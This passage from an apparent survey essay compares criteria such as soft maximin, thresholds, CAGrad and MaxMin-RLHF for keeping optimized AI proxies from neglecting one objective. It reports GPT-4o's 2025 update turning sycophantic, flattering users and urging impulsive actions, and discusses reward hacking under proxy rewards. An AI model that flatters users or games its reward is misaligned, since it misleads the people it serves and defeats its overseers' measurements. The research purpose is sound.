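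Smith and colleagues also compared f with an earlier function, −exp(−x), which stays below zero however large x becomes. Their agents had to balance food and drink, and could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold square was worth 16 times as much as a visit to the food square, the agent using f spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold square, compared with 40 for the agent using the earlier function. The agent using f ended up with slightly less food and drink but far more gold. With the earlier function, increasing the value of gold eventually made the agent collect it less often, because it soon had so much that more made almost no difference.

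### Thresholds and target ranges

A designer can replace the smooth curve with a minimum threshold for one objective and let the agent pursue another once the first meets it. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) applies this to agents with one score for their task and another for their impact on the world. The agent first tries to bring its impact score up to the threshold, then maximizes its task score among the actions that meet it.

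Smith and colleagues compared this method with soft maximin and a plain sum in four small grid worlds. In two, an agent delivers bottles. Carrying two at once saves time, but the agent may drop one. A dropped bottle breaks in one version and can be picked up in the other. In the third, an agent can walk through two doors or take a longer route around them. The best plan is to go through the doors and close them behind it. The fourth is the box puzzle from the work on relative reachability, where the quick route wedges the box in a corner.

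Each agent saw its task and impact scores, but not the performance score the researchers used to judge it. The table shows that score after 5,000 practice episodes, with the average during practice in brackets.

| Task | Plain sum | Soft maximin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 (1.5) | 36.0 (6.5) | 36.0 (1.8) |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 (28.8) | 43.6 (28.0) | 43.6 (27.1) |
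| Doors | 25.0 (−0.5) | 43.0 (4.4) | 43.0 (3.9) |
| Box | −4.0 (−15.0) | 4.4 (−10.3) | 40.0 (10.8) |

Soft maximin and the threshold did equally well on three tasks after training, but soft maximin did better during training, which matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes have consequences. The threshold did far better on the box task. If every soft maximin agent ended that task with either 40 or −4, their average of 4.4 means only about a fifth learned the safe route.

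The threshold agent was slow to learn the breakable-bottles task because it sometimes stopped doing anything useful. Once it held two bottles, it couldn't put one down, and any move risked dropping one and missing the impact threshold. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and expect it to become more likely as the number of objectives grows, since almost any action will harm something. They suggest that an agent ask a person for help when its rule blocks an action it would choose under a plain sum and it has no other usable plan.

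Soft maximin and the threshold agent are both sensitive to the scale of the impact scores. Multiplying the scores by ten raised soft maximin's result on the box task from 4.4 to 40. Dividing them by ten on the doors task lowered the threshold agent's result from 43 to 25, while soft maximin stayed at 43. Dividing them by 100 on the breakable-bottles task lowered soft maximin's result to 7.0, below the plain sum's 26.4. Someone who already knows what level of impact is acceptable can choose a threshold directly, but otherwise a smooth function is easier to use.

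Even with a threshold on every objective, an agent still maximizes something once it has met them all. Vamplew and colleagues, in their paper on utility-based reinforcement learning, suggest a score that falls when the agent goes past its target. For a single objective with a target of ω, the score is the negative of the distance between the total reward and ω.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a target to several measures at once. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, such as any mix of ten apples and oranges costing at most one euro each. The agent never combines the measures into one number. At every step, it narrows the set into still-achievable targets for the states that might come next. For example, if one action leads to a total of 0 and another to 10, the agent can achieve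 an expected total of 5 by choosing between them with equal probability.

The no-loss rule fits this framework if each measure must stay at or above its default and below some upper limit. But the guarantee covers only expected totals, so a policy can meet it and still cause a loss in half of all cases. Dima and colleagues use the freedom left within the target set to choose cautious actions.

### Updates that help every task

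The same conflict arises when a neural network learns several tasks. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its average error, and a step that helps one task may harm another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes CAGrad, a method that chooses each step by its effect on the task that benefits least.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of task i's error, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises that error fastest. If an update moves the parameters a small distance α in the direction −d, task i's error falls by about α · (gᵢ · d). CAGrad chooses d to

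maximize minᵢ (gᵢ · d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

where g₀ is the average gradient and c controls how far the update may depart from it. Since the improvements are relative to the error before the step, the default is the current model, and CAGrad maximizes the worst gain over it.

Suppose two tasks have gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), so their average is (1.5, 0.5). The table shows how much each task improves per unit of α.

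| Update | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient (c = 0) | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 4.21 | −0.11 | 2.05 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 3.76 | 0.12 | 1.94 |

Following the average gradient harms task 2. CAGrad prevents this only if c is above about 0.45, and doing so reduces the average improvement.

When c is below 1, d stays close enough to g₀ that the average error still falls. Liu and colleagues prove that training then converges to a point where no small step can improve the average error. CAGrad therefore protects the worst-served task along the way, but the total determines where training ends. A task can finish with a higher error than it started with, because the default resets after every update and small losses can accumulate, as they do under Turner's 2% margin.

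An older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), corresponds to letting c grow without limit. It follows a direction that improves every task and stops when there isn't one. No task gets worse if the steps are small enough, but training may stop anywhere on the Pareto boundary, depending on where it began.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on indoor images, where a network had to label objects, estimate depth and predict the angles of surfaces. The angle predictions suffer when one network learns all three tasks. Their average error was 25.0 degrees for a network trained on that task alone, 28.2 for ordinary joint training, 26.3 for CAGrad and 24.9 for MGDA. But MGDA scored only 30.5 on labeling objects, compared with 39.3 for ordinary joint training and 39.8 for CAGrad. Across all the measures, CAGrad did 0.2% worse on average than separate networks, MGDA 1.4% worse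 and ordinary joint training 5.6% worse.

CAGrad reduced the harm to the worst-served task without removing it, and the average improved too. The same happened with ten robot-manipulation tasks, where the success rate was 49% with a basic shared model, 83% with CAGrad, and 90% with a separate agent for each task. Protecting the weakest task did not lower the average in these tests because ordinary joint training wasn't reaching the best available average.

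### Training for several groups of people

The objectives can also be the interests of different groups. Minimizing the worst-off group's error instead of the average error is known as group distributionally robust optimization. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this method could fail with large networks. The networks fit every training example almost perfectly, so no group had a high error during training, and the groups' errors differed only on new examples. Keeping the networks from fitting the training data so closely allowed the method to raise worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy remained high.

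The same issue arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the language model's expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model averages the preferences of different groups in proportion to their size. They prove a lower bound on how far a group's result falls short of what a model trained only for that group could achieve. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

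In one test, the reward model predicted the preferences of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with one for each group of people. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the language model to increase that reward.

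Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, using movie reviews. Four-fifths of the preference data favored positive sentiment and the rest favored short answers. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive but long answers, while MaxMin-RLHF produced answers that were positive and short.

They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 simulate people in three pairs of groups. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with each pair's average in brackets.

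| Groups | One reward, 10:1 | One reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% (50.1%) | 56.0%, 52.0% (54.0%) | 57.5%, 60.0% (58.8%) |
| Pair 2 | 54.0%, 46.0% (50.0%) | 53.7%, 54.0% (53.9%) | 54.5%, 56.0% (55.3%) |
| Pair 3 | 56.0%, 45.0% (50.5%) | 55.9%, 52.6% (54.2%) | 57.8%, 55.6% (56.7%) |

A rate below 50% means the group would have been better off with the original model. With ten-to-one data, ordinary RLHF harmed the minority in all three pairs. In two of them the average was still above 50%, so the total rose while one objective did worse.

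MaxMin-RLHF raised both groups above 50% and also had the highest averages. However, it learned from evenly divided groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 column, where its advantage is 1 to 5 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a point or two mean little.

Maximin also depends on where each group's reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary because the standard reward model predicts choices only from the difference between two answers' rewards. Measuring each group's reward as a gain over the original model would remove this ambiguity, and maximin would then maximize the smallest gain.

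*MPO* (2025) shows that this kind of training generalizes the more common approach of training on a weighted sum of rewards. Choosing the weights that minimize the sum gives the maximin objective, as in the earlier derivation for gains. *MPO* uses this connection to combine models after training, which avoids some of the computation needed to train a new one.

Training to raise the lowest score doesn't always raise it the most. *APPA* (2026) combines feedback from several groups using weights that adapt during training. In a test based on opinion surveys from different countries, this training raised the worst-served group's alignment score from between 0.66 and 0.72 to between about 0.81 and 0.84 across three language models. A comparison method that trained on the minimum made the groups' scores fairly equal, but partly by leaving them all lower than they could have been. Its worst-group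 score and its average were both lower than *APPA*'s.

A softened minimum can also apply to what people are able to do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide variety of possible goals. The measure allows for people's limited rationality and gives more weight to people with little power.

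For example, if two people have power of 1 and 10, an inequality-averse measure that takes the negative sum of the reciprocals gives −(1/1 + 1/10) = −1.1. Changing their power to 2 and 5 raises this to −0.7, although total power falls from 11 to 7. If the original levels are the default, the change would probably violate non-obstruction, because the stronger person loses half of their power. This kind of measure limits how much the AI can neglect the weakest person, but doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps the power they had.

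### Hopeless and noisy objectives

Maximin works badly when the worst-served objective can't improve. Suppose a network predicts yes-or-no answers for three groups, and one group's answers are random coin flips. The network's average error for that group, measured by cross-entropy, can't go below 0.69. Minimizing the worst error then gives no reason to reduce the other groups' errors below 0.69, even if they could fall to 0.1. Comparing each group's error with the lowest possible for that group would avoid this, because the random group would have no shortfall once its error reached 0.69, but those lowest possible errors would have to be known or estimated.

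MGDA has an extreme form of this problem. If one task's gradient is zero, MGDA stops training on all the tasks, because no update can improve that one in the short run. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to classify images from only 500 labeled examples, with two additional tasks to help. Its accuracy was 67.1% with a standard method for weighting the tasks. Adding MGDA, which neglected the main task, lowered accuracy to 49.3%, while adding CAGrad instead raised it to 68.3%.

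Softening the minimum lets other objectives count, but one with a very low score can still dominate. Under soft maximin, improving an objective from −5 to −4.99 is worth about 1.48, more than raising another objective from 0 to 3. An agent could therefore put nearly all its effort into an objective that it can barely improve.

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose 100 objectives all have a true score of 0, and an agent estimates each one with a typical error of 1. The lowest estimate will average about −2.5, or about −1.5 with ten objectives. Maximin directs effort toward whichever objective happens to have the worst estimate, whereas errors in a sum partly cancel. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that noisy estimates also cause problems for agents that use thresholds, because a small error near a threshold can change which action the agent chooses.

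Small groups are especially exposed to this problem because they provide little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF get worse as its share of the population shrinks. The rule still gives priority to the group with the lowest reward, but the model of what that group wants becomes less accurate. Its method learns traits the groups share, so the majority's data can improve the minority's reward model. This is unlikely to help much with preferences that only the minority has.

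### Comparing a trained model with its base model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) also uses a default but measures the result by a single total. The default is a base policy, such as a language model before RLHF, and the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leads to a lower expected true reward than the base policy had.

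They also prove a bound on how badly this can go. If r is the correlation, G is the rise in the proxy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the base policy's, the true reward rises by at least

(G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For example, if r = 0.8 and G = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 when χ² is 9. When χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the policy might be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize this measure of distance during training.

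RLHF normally measures distance by KL divergence instead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that keeping this divergence small may not be enough. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the base model.

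Suppose the base model produces an answer with an error of 100 million or more once in 10¹⁶ attempts. A new policy that produces such answers once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves the same way, raises its expected reward by at least 10,000. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.003, and almost all of its answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so this example may not describe current RLHF, but they warn that other sources of reward could be different.

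Both papers compare the new policy with a sensible default, but a single total can rise even when one objective gets worse. For example, the department's move from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 9, 1) wouldn't count as reward hacking, although originality loses 3 points.

One could instead apply Laidlaw and colleagues' definition to each objective separately, which would make it a no-loss test with the base policy as the default. But their bound would be less useful, because it requires the proxy to correlate with the objective being tested. If originality didn't correlate with publication count in the department's ordinary work, the bound wouldn't apply to originality.

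### The GPT-4o update and an objective that nobody measured

None of these methods can protect an objective that is missing from the list. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

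OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each seemed helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests comparing two versions seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch the update.

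If we take the previous version of GPT-4o as the default, the update probably looked like an improvement in total. It might also have passed a no-loss test on the measured objectives. A different criterion wouldn't have helped unless those objectives had included the user's interest in honest answers. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the update made ChatGPT worse overall or only in this respect.

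Adding the missing objective might not have been enough if OpenAI had judged the update by a total, since better user ratings could have outweighed a poor sycophancy score. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. One such problem would then be enough to block a launch, much as a loss on one objective is enough to fail the no-loss test, but someone still has to decide how much sycophancy is too much.

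## Which criterion better describes the harm

Deciding how much sycophancy is too much means deciding how much one objective may lose for the sake of the others. That depends partly on whether the objectives are rival candidates for one true goal, parts of a single value, or the interests of different people.

### Three readings of "objective"

In Armstrong's robot example, the scores belong to rival candidates. If we read the university department's move from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 9, 1) this way, people end up either 5 better off or 3 worse off, and nobody knows which. If the three candidates are equally likely, the expected gain is about 2.33. Marklund and colleagues judge agents by this kind of average. They include the designer's uncertainty about the reward function, because even people who could eventually write down what they want don't know at the outset which code expresses it.

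An average requires probabilities, and *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) lists rules from decision theory for people who lack them. Someone with no probabilities can maximize the utility of the worst case or minimize the largest regret. Someone who can narrow the probabilities to a range can maximize the lowest expected utility within it. This last calculation is the same as giving every objective a minimum weight, with probabilities in place of weights.

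Happiness and beauty in Neth's example are parts of a single value, so the natural criterion is true utility, which measures how good the whole outcome is. Losing beauty is bad only to the extent that it makes the whole outcome worse, so the loss does no harm if the added happiness is worth more.

Neth points out that the features in the same model can also be the well-being of different people, who can each have complaints. Suppose the scores in the move from (1, 6, 6, 5) to (3, 4, 6, 5) belong to four people. The first person was the worst off and had the strongest claim to be helped. The second loses 2 points and can complain of being harmed. Maximin reflects the first person's claim, and the worst gain reflects the second person's complaint. The total reflects neither, because it is 18 both before and after the move.

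| What the objectives are | What a loss of 3 on one of them means | Natural criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival candidates for the true goal | A chance that everything is 3 worse | Expected gain, or the worst case if there are no probabilities |
| Parts of a single value | One part is worse, and perhaps the whole | True utility |
| Interests of different people | Someone is certainly 3 worse off | The claims of the worst-off, or of those made worse off |

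Adding up harms to people also ignores how the harm is distributed among groups. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of one poor minority. The sums are equal, but most people would feel very differently about the two policies. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty, α, to the sum if the average harm in any group on a list made in advance exceeds the average in the whole population by more than β. If α is large enough, a policy that singles out no listed group always ranks above one that does. If every policy singles out a listed group, they all receive the penalty, and the one with the smallest sum ranks first.

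An argument by the philosopher Alastair Norcross makes it harder to give up adding up harms across people. Most people think one premature death is a greater harm than any number of moderate headaches. Yet they think it reasonable for five million people with headaches to drive out for medicine, at a one-in-a-million risk of death each, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risk. They also think that exposing five million people to the same risk from a poisonous gas is worse than one death. Together, these judgments form a cycle. Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the two judgments are not about the same risk.

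### The worst gain as a detector

The case for the worst gain doesn't depend on a complaint by anyone. It works even for parts of a single value:

1. Optimizing a proxy does harm if it brings true utility below its default.
2. True utility rises whenever one objective rises and the others stay the same.
3. Therefore, if no objective ends below its default, true utility doesn't either.
4. Therefore, whenever true utility falls below its default, the worst gain is negative.

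Step 3 follows because changing the scores one at a time from their default values to their outcome values never lowers a score, and so never lowers true utility. This holds for any utility function that rises with every objective, including ones that aren't weighted totals, so someone can use the test without knowing the weights or even the form of the function.

Premise 2 is open to doubt because, as Neth notes, a feature may be an aspect of the world that isn't a dimension of value. For example, engagement with a recommender may be good up to a point and harmful beyond it, so every score could rise while true utility fell. A designer could restore the premise by replacing "engagement" with "engagement that people are glad of afterward", but that is much harder to measure. The list of features must also be complete, and OpenAI's list of evaluations for GPT-4o was incomplete.

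A more serious objection is that the worst gain is also negative for every worthwhile trade, as in Collman's example of one goal losing 1 while all the others gain 10. The problem gets worse with more objectives. Suppose a change affects ten objectives independently, and each is as likely to gain any given amount as to lose it. The total then falls half the time, but at least one objective loses in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Learning that some objective has lost therefore raises the probability of a lower total only from 50% to about 50.05%. With two objectives, the probability would rise to 67%. If no objective has lost, the total cannot have fallen.

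A negative worst gain shows that the objectives conflict, but not whether the result was worth the loss. A defender of this criterion can accept that and use the test only as a first step. The test identifies which objective lost, and people then judge whether the loss was justified. This is more informative than a single number, but the judgment still requires weighting the objectives in some way.

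Describing the harm also requires a measure of how bad the loss is. Marklund and colleagues observe that a robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but does not cause a catastrophe. They reject the best possible outcome as a yardstick because an outcome can fall short of it and still be an improvement. They also reject the worst possible outcome, because a malicious agent would aim for that, whereas the usual worry is about damage as a by-product. For example, people who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals in it, but less than if they had set out to torture them.

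Instead, they use "orthogonal value", which is roughly what the world would be worth if it took a very simple course unrelated to what people want. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far an agent moves the world's value from what it would be without the agent toward this much lower value. The same could be done for a single objective. If originality would be 0 in a department that had never cared about it, a fall from 4 to 1 undoes 75% of what people had achieved, and a fall from 4 to 3.9 undoes 2.5%. Unlike the size of the worst gain, these percentages don't depend on the scale's units or zero point, but someone has to estimate a second reference point for every objective.

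Another way to ignore tiny losses is to replace the default with a range. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, guests at a child's birthday party normally spend between $15 and $20 on a gift, so a gift in that range neither harms nor benefits the child. If ordinary originality ranged from 3.5 to 4.5, a score of 3.9 would be no harm, and a score of 1 would be a harm of 2.5.

### When the total already includes neglect

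Most research judges a proxy by one overall number, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does with Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A defender of this approach can argue that the total looks inadequate only because the examples use plain sums, in which enough of one objective makes up for any shortage of another. If true utility has diminishing returns, severe neglect of one objective already lowers it sharply, and no separate test is necessary.

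A shopping model makes this exact. An agent spends a household's budget B on k goods. The household's true utility from amounts x₁, …, xₖ is

u = c₁ log x₁ + … + cₖ log xₖ

where cⱼ is the importance of good j and the logarithms are natural. For simplicity, let the weights add up to 1. If the agent spends a share fⱼ of the budget on good j, which has price pⱼ, then xⱼ = fⱼB/pⱼ and

u = Σ cⱼ log fⱼ + Σ cⱼ log(B/pⱼ)

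The agent can't affect the second sum. The first sum is highest when fⱼ = cⱼ for every good, because an extra dollar then adds the same utility wherever the agent spends it. So the best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its importance.

Now suppose the agent has only estimates of the weights, ĉⱼ, which also add up to 1. It spends a share ĉⱼ on each good, and the household loses

Σ cⱼ log cⱼ − Σ cⱼ log ĉⱼ = Σ cⱼ log(cⱼ/ĉⱼ)

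compared with the best plan. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true weights from the estimated ones, the same measure that RLHF uses to limit how far a model departs from its starting point. It is zero when two sets of shares or probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If the true weights added up to C instead of 1, the loss would be C times the divergence.

Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for food, 0.3 for heating and 0.2 for medicine. The table shows what happens as the agent underestimates the weight on medicine and divides the rest of the money correctly between food and heating. Because the weights add up to 1, we can also express each loss as an equivalent cut in the whole budget.

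| Share spent on medicine | Loss of utility | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.43 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 1.34 | 74% |
| 0% | Unlimited | 100% |

Halving the spending on medicine does little damage, but forgetting medicine entirely is as bad as losing all the money. With a plain sum and equal prices, the best plan would be to spend everything on food, and forgetting medicine would do no harm.

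Even so, a logarithmic total can rise while one good falls sharply. Suppose the household starts with half the budget and spends it correctly. The agent then doubles the budget but spends only 1% of it on medicine. Utility rises by log 2 − 0.43, or about 0.26, although the household gets a tenth as much medicine as before. If medicine is one part of a single value and the weights are right, this is a good trade. If only one member of the household needs medicine, that person has a complaint that the total doesn't reflect.

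Using the total also requires knowing how quickly returns diminish. When the department moves from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 9, 1), the sum of the logarithms rises from 4.16 to 4.39, so the move is still an improvement. If returns diminish faster, so that a score of x is worth −1/x, the sum falls from −0.75 to −1.22 and the move is harmful.

A proxy is likely to get this curvature wrong because ordinary experience provides little evidence about it. If originality has only varied between 3.8 and 4.2, a straight line can match its logarithm to within about 0.0013 over that range. At a score of 1, the same line is off by 0.64, and the error grows without limit as the score approaches zero. The designers' data therefore fit both a utility function in which neglect hardly matters and one in which it is disastrous.

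Neth describes the general difficulty as a choice between broad and narrow utility functions. Broad ones depend on enough features of the world to be plausible measures of value, but nobody can write them down. The narrow ones that people can write down are the proxies that fail. A total with the right curvature is a broad utility function, so it may correctly define harm to a single value and still be useless for testing whether that harm has occurred.

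### Maximin and where each objective started

Maximin needs no estimate of curvature once the scores are on a common scale. If the scores measure the well-being of different people, maximin gives absolute priority to whoever has least. It can also be exactly right for parts of a single value, if each part is useless without the others. In a recipe that needs equal amounts of flour and butter, the smaller amount determines how much anyone can bake, so the minimum is the true utility.

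However, maximin has a serious weakness as a description of the harm proxies cause, because it ignores where each objective started. Suppose an agent optimizes only the first of two objectives and changes (2, 9) to (4, 4). Under maximin this is an improvement, because the worst level doubles, even though the omitted objective has lost 5 points and the total has fallen from 11 to 8. The worst level would fall below its starting value only if the omitted objective lost more than 7 of its 9 points.

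One advantage of ignoring the starting point is that nobody can escape criticism by choosing a convenient default. Beckers and colleagues see this problem in *Counterfactual harm*, which takes no treatment as the default in its example of two treatments. With that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so if avoiding harm were all that mattered, treating nobody would be better than giving the treatment that cures 80% of patients and kills the rest.

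In *Counterfactual harm*, a weak enough penalty on harm avoids that result, but Beckers and colleagues prefer to change the default. Since effective treatments exist, they take being cured as the default utility and compare each treatment with every alternative. Under the treatment that never kills anyone, 20% of patients still die. If the treatments' effects are independent, the other treatment would have saved four-fifths of them, so choosing the gentler one harms 16% of all patients. The treatment that sometimes kills harms 20%. The gentler treatment is still less harmful, but the relative gap is much smaller than with the original figures of 0% and 10%, and doing nothing no longer counts as harmless. A comparison with a default can therefore count neglect as harm if the default is high enough.

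### When the proxy is too cautious

A designer who doesn't know which criterion is correct could use a cautious one as the proxy. Armstrong considers this possibility in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. In the usual story, a proxy U and a true goal V agree under ordinary conditions, but as an agent pushes U higher, V grows more slowly and eventually falls. Another goal, V′ = 2U − V, also agrees with U under ordinary conditions, but when V starts to fall, V′ rises more than twice as fast as U. An agent that optimizes U would then score higher on V′ than expected. Armstrong concludes that people who expect a proxy to fail must already believe something specific about human values.

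Commenters objected that V′ is artificial because its definition includes the proxy U, so it's no surprise that the two stay correlated. Armstrong replied that one could equally define V as 2U − V′. But this symmetry doesn't make V and V′ equally likely to be someone's goal. As one commenter pointed out, if U is GDP and V is human flourishing, then V′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants.

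In a more natural example from Armstrong, the proxy is the utility of the worst-off person and the true goal is average or total utility. The average can't be below the minimum, so if an agent could keep raising the minimum forever, the average would eventually have to rise too. But with limited resources, the average can fall a long way. Changing four people's utilities from (10, 10, 10, 2) to (3, 3, 3, 3) raises the minimum from 2 to 3 and lowers the average from 8 to 3. For someone who cares about the average, this is an ordinary proxy failure rather than a reverse one.

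Armstrong also mentions using log V as a proxy for V. A commenter replied that maximizing either leads to the same actions unless outcomes are uncertain, because both rank outcomes in the same order. The choice matters more when the agent takes the logarithm of each objective before adding them, as in the shopping model. The next table uses the same household, with equal prices and correct weights, and varies only whether the agent and the household add up the logarithms of the quantities of goods or the quantities themselves.

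| | True utility is a sum of logarithms | True utility is a plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Agent maximizes the sum of logarithms | No loss | 24% below the best possible |
| Agent maximizes the plain sum | Unlimited loss | No loss |

An agent that wrongly assumes diminishing returns divides the money 50–30–20 and achieves 0.38 when 0.50 was possible. An agent that wrongly assumes a plain sum spends all the money on food. In this example, too much caution does much less harm than too little, which is a reason to use a softened criterion even when the true criterion may be a sum. But a softened criterion protects only the goods on the agent's list.

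How fragile values seem also depends on how people divide them into variables. Armstrong suggests that neglect would be a smaller problem if the basic variables were smoothed minimums of the original ones. For example, a proxy that measured the lower of "friendship" and "fun" could not rise far while either one disappeared.

### What people choose when they have to compromise

When the objectives are different people's interests, researchers can ask people which outcomes they find acceptable. The Nash product is a natural alternative to the sum and the minimum. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that the mean scores balanced and unbalanced outcomes the same if their totals are equal, while the minimum may not change when someone other than the worst-off person gains. The product avoids both problems when all utilities are positive.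 Its ranking of outcomes also doesn't depend on the units of utility, as in Nash's bargaining problem, and *FairFRESH* (2026) proves the same for recommending food to households.

Moore and colleagues tested the sum of the benefits against their product. Participants imagined advising a local health department and chose the "best compromise" among three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waiting times, shortened journeys, lowered the cost of a visit or lengthened people's lives. In one scenario, the benefits to the three groups were (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) or (51, 51, 51). The second proposal has the largest sum, 203, and the third has the largest product.

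When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers used 18 of these in each of four contexts and collected three answers per version, for 216 answers per condition. Participants saw a chart whose largest area matched the largest sum, a chart whose largest volume matched the largest product, both charts, or neither. The last column of the table comes from separate scenarios in which the two rules agreed. Random guessing would give 33% in every column.

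| Charts | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose neither | Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The preference for the product was strongest with the area chart, even though that chart should have favored the sum if people had simply followed the charts. Without charts, many participants seem to have struggled with the numbers, since fewer than half chose the proposal that was best by both rules. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), a peer-reviewed conference version, reports the same overall preference.

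Participants also preferred the product to the minimum when the two favored different options. The researchers also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. The product did better at most strengths of the penalty, but at two moderate strengths the two rules favored the same options in every scenario. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who think like Nash bargainers from people who add up benefits and moderately dislike inequality.

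It also cannot distinguish either of them from people who care only about the total but assume diminishing returns. Moore and colleagues point out that maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. If a participant thinks the first 50 days off a waiting time matter more than the next 50, choosing (51, 51, 51) may maximize the total benefit. The results are therefore evidence against adding up raw quantities, but they don't rule out adding up what those quantities are worth to people.

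The wording of the question matters too. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) defines a compromise as the policy that maximizes the minimum utility, on a scale that makes people's utilities comparable. Someone who understands the word similarly may choose a balanced proposal as the best compromise without thinking it the best outcome. The participants were also all U.S. adults who had passed a chart-reading test, which only about 20% of applicants did.

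The most important limitation for judging proxies is that no group loses in these scenarios. Every group starts from zero and gains at least 1 under every proposal, so the worst level and the worst gain are the same number. An experiment could separate them by starting every group at 51 and asking participants whether to move to (101, 101, 1). The product of the levels would fall, as it does in the original scenario, but participants would be taking 50 from one group instead of declining to give it 50. The experiment could also vary the starting levels to test whether people object more to a low level or to a loss.

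Even a clear answer would leave open whether a conflict between utilitarianism and people's moral intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions, a question Caviola and Greene raise in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*. People's judgments are direct evidence if the aim is a system whose decisions they will accept, but the judgments might be mistaken about what is best. These judgments also provide little evidence about rival candidates for one goal, where the disagreement is about what is true rather than how to divide something fairly.

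There is some evidence that people judge outcomes against a default. Beckers and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the setting was described as low-value or high-value, although they knew that the setting didn't affect the odds. The experimenters think the setting changed how much participants valued the money. The results also fit the explanation suggested by Beckers and colleagues, who think the setting may instead have changed the default, so that the same payoff felt like a loss in one setting but not in the other.
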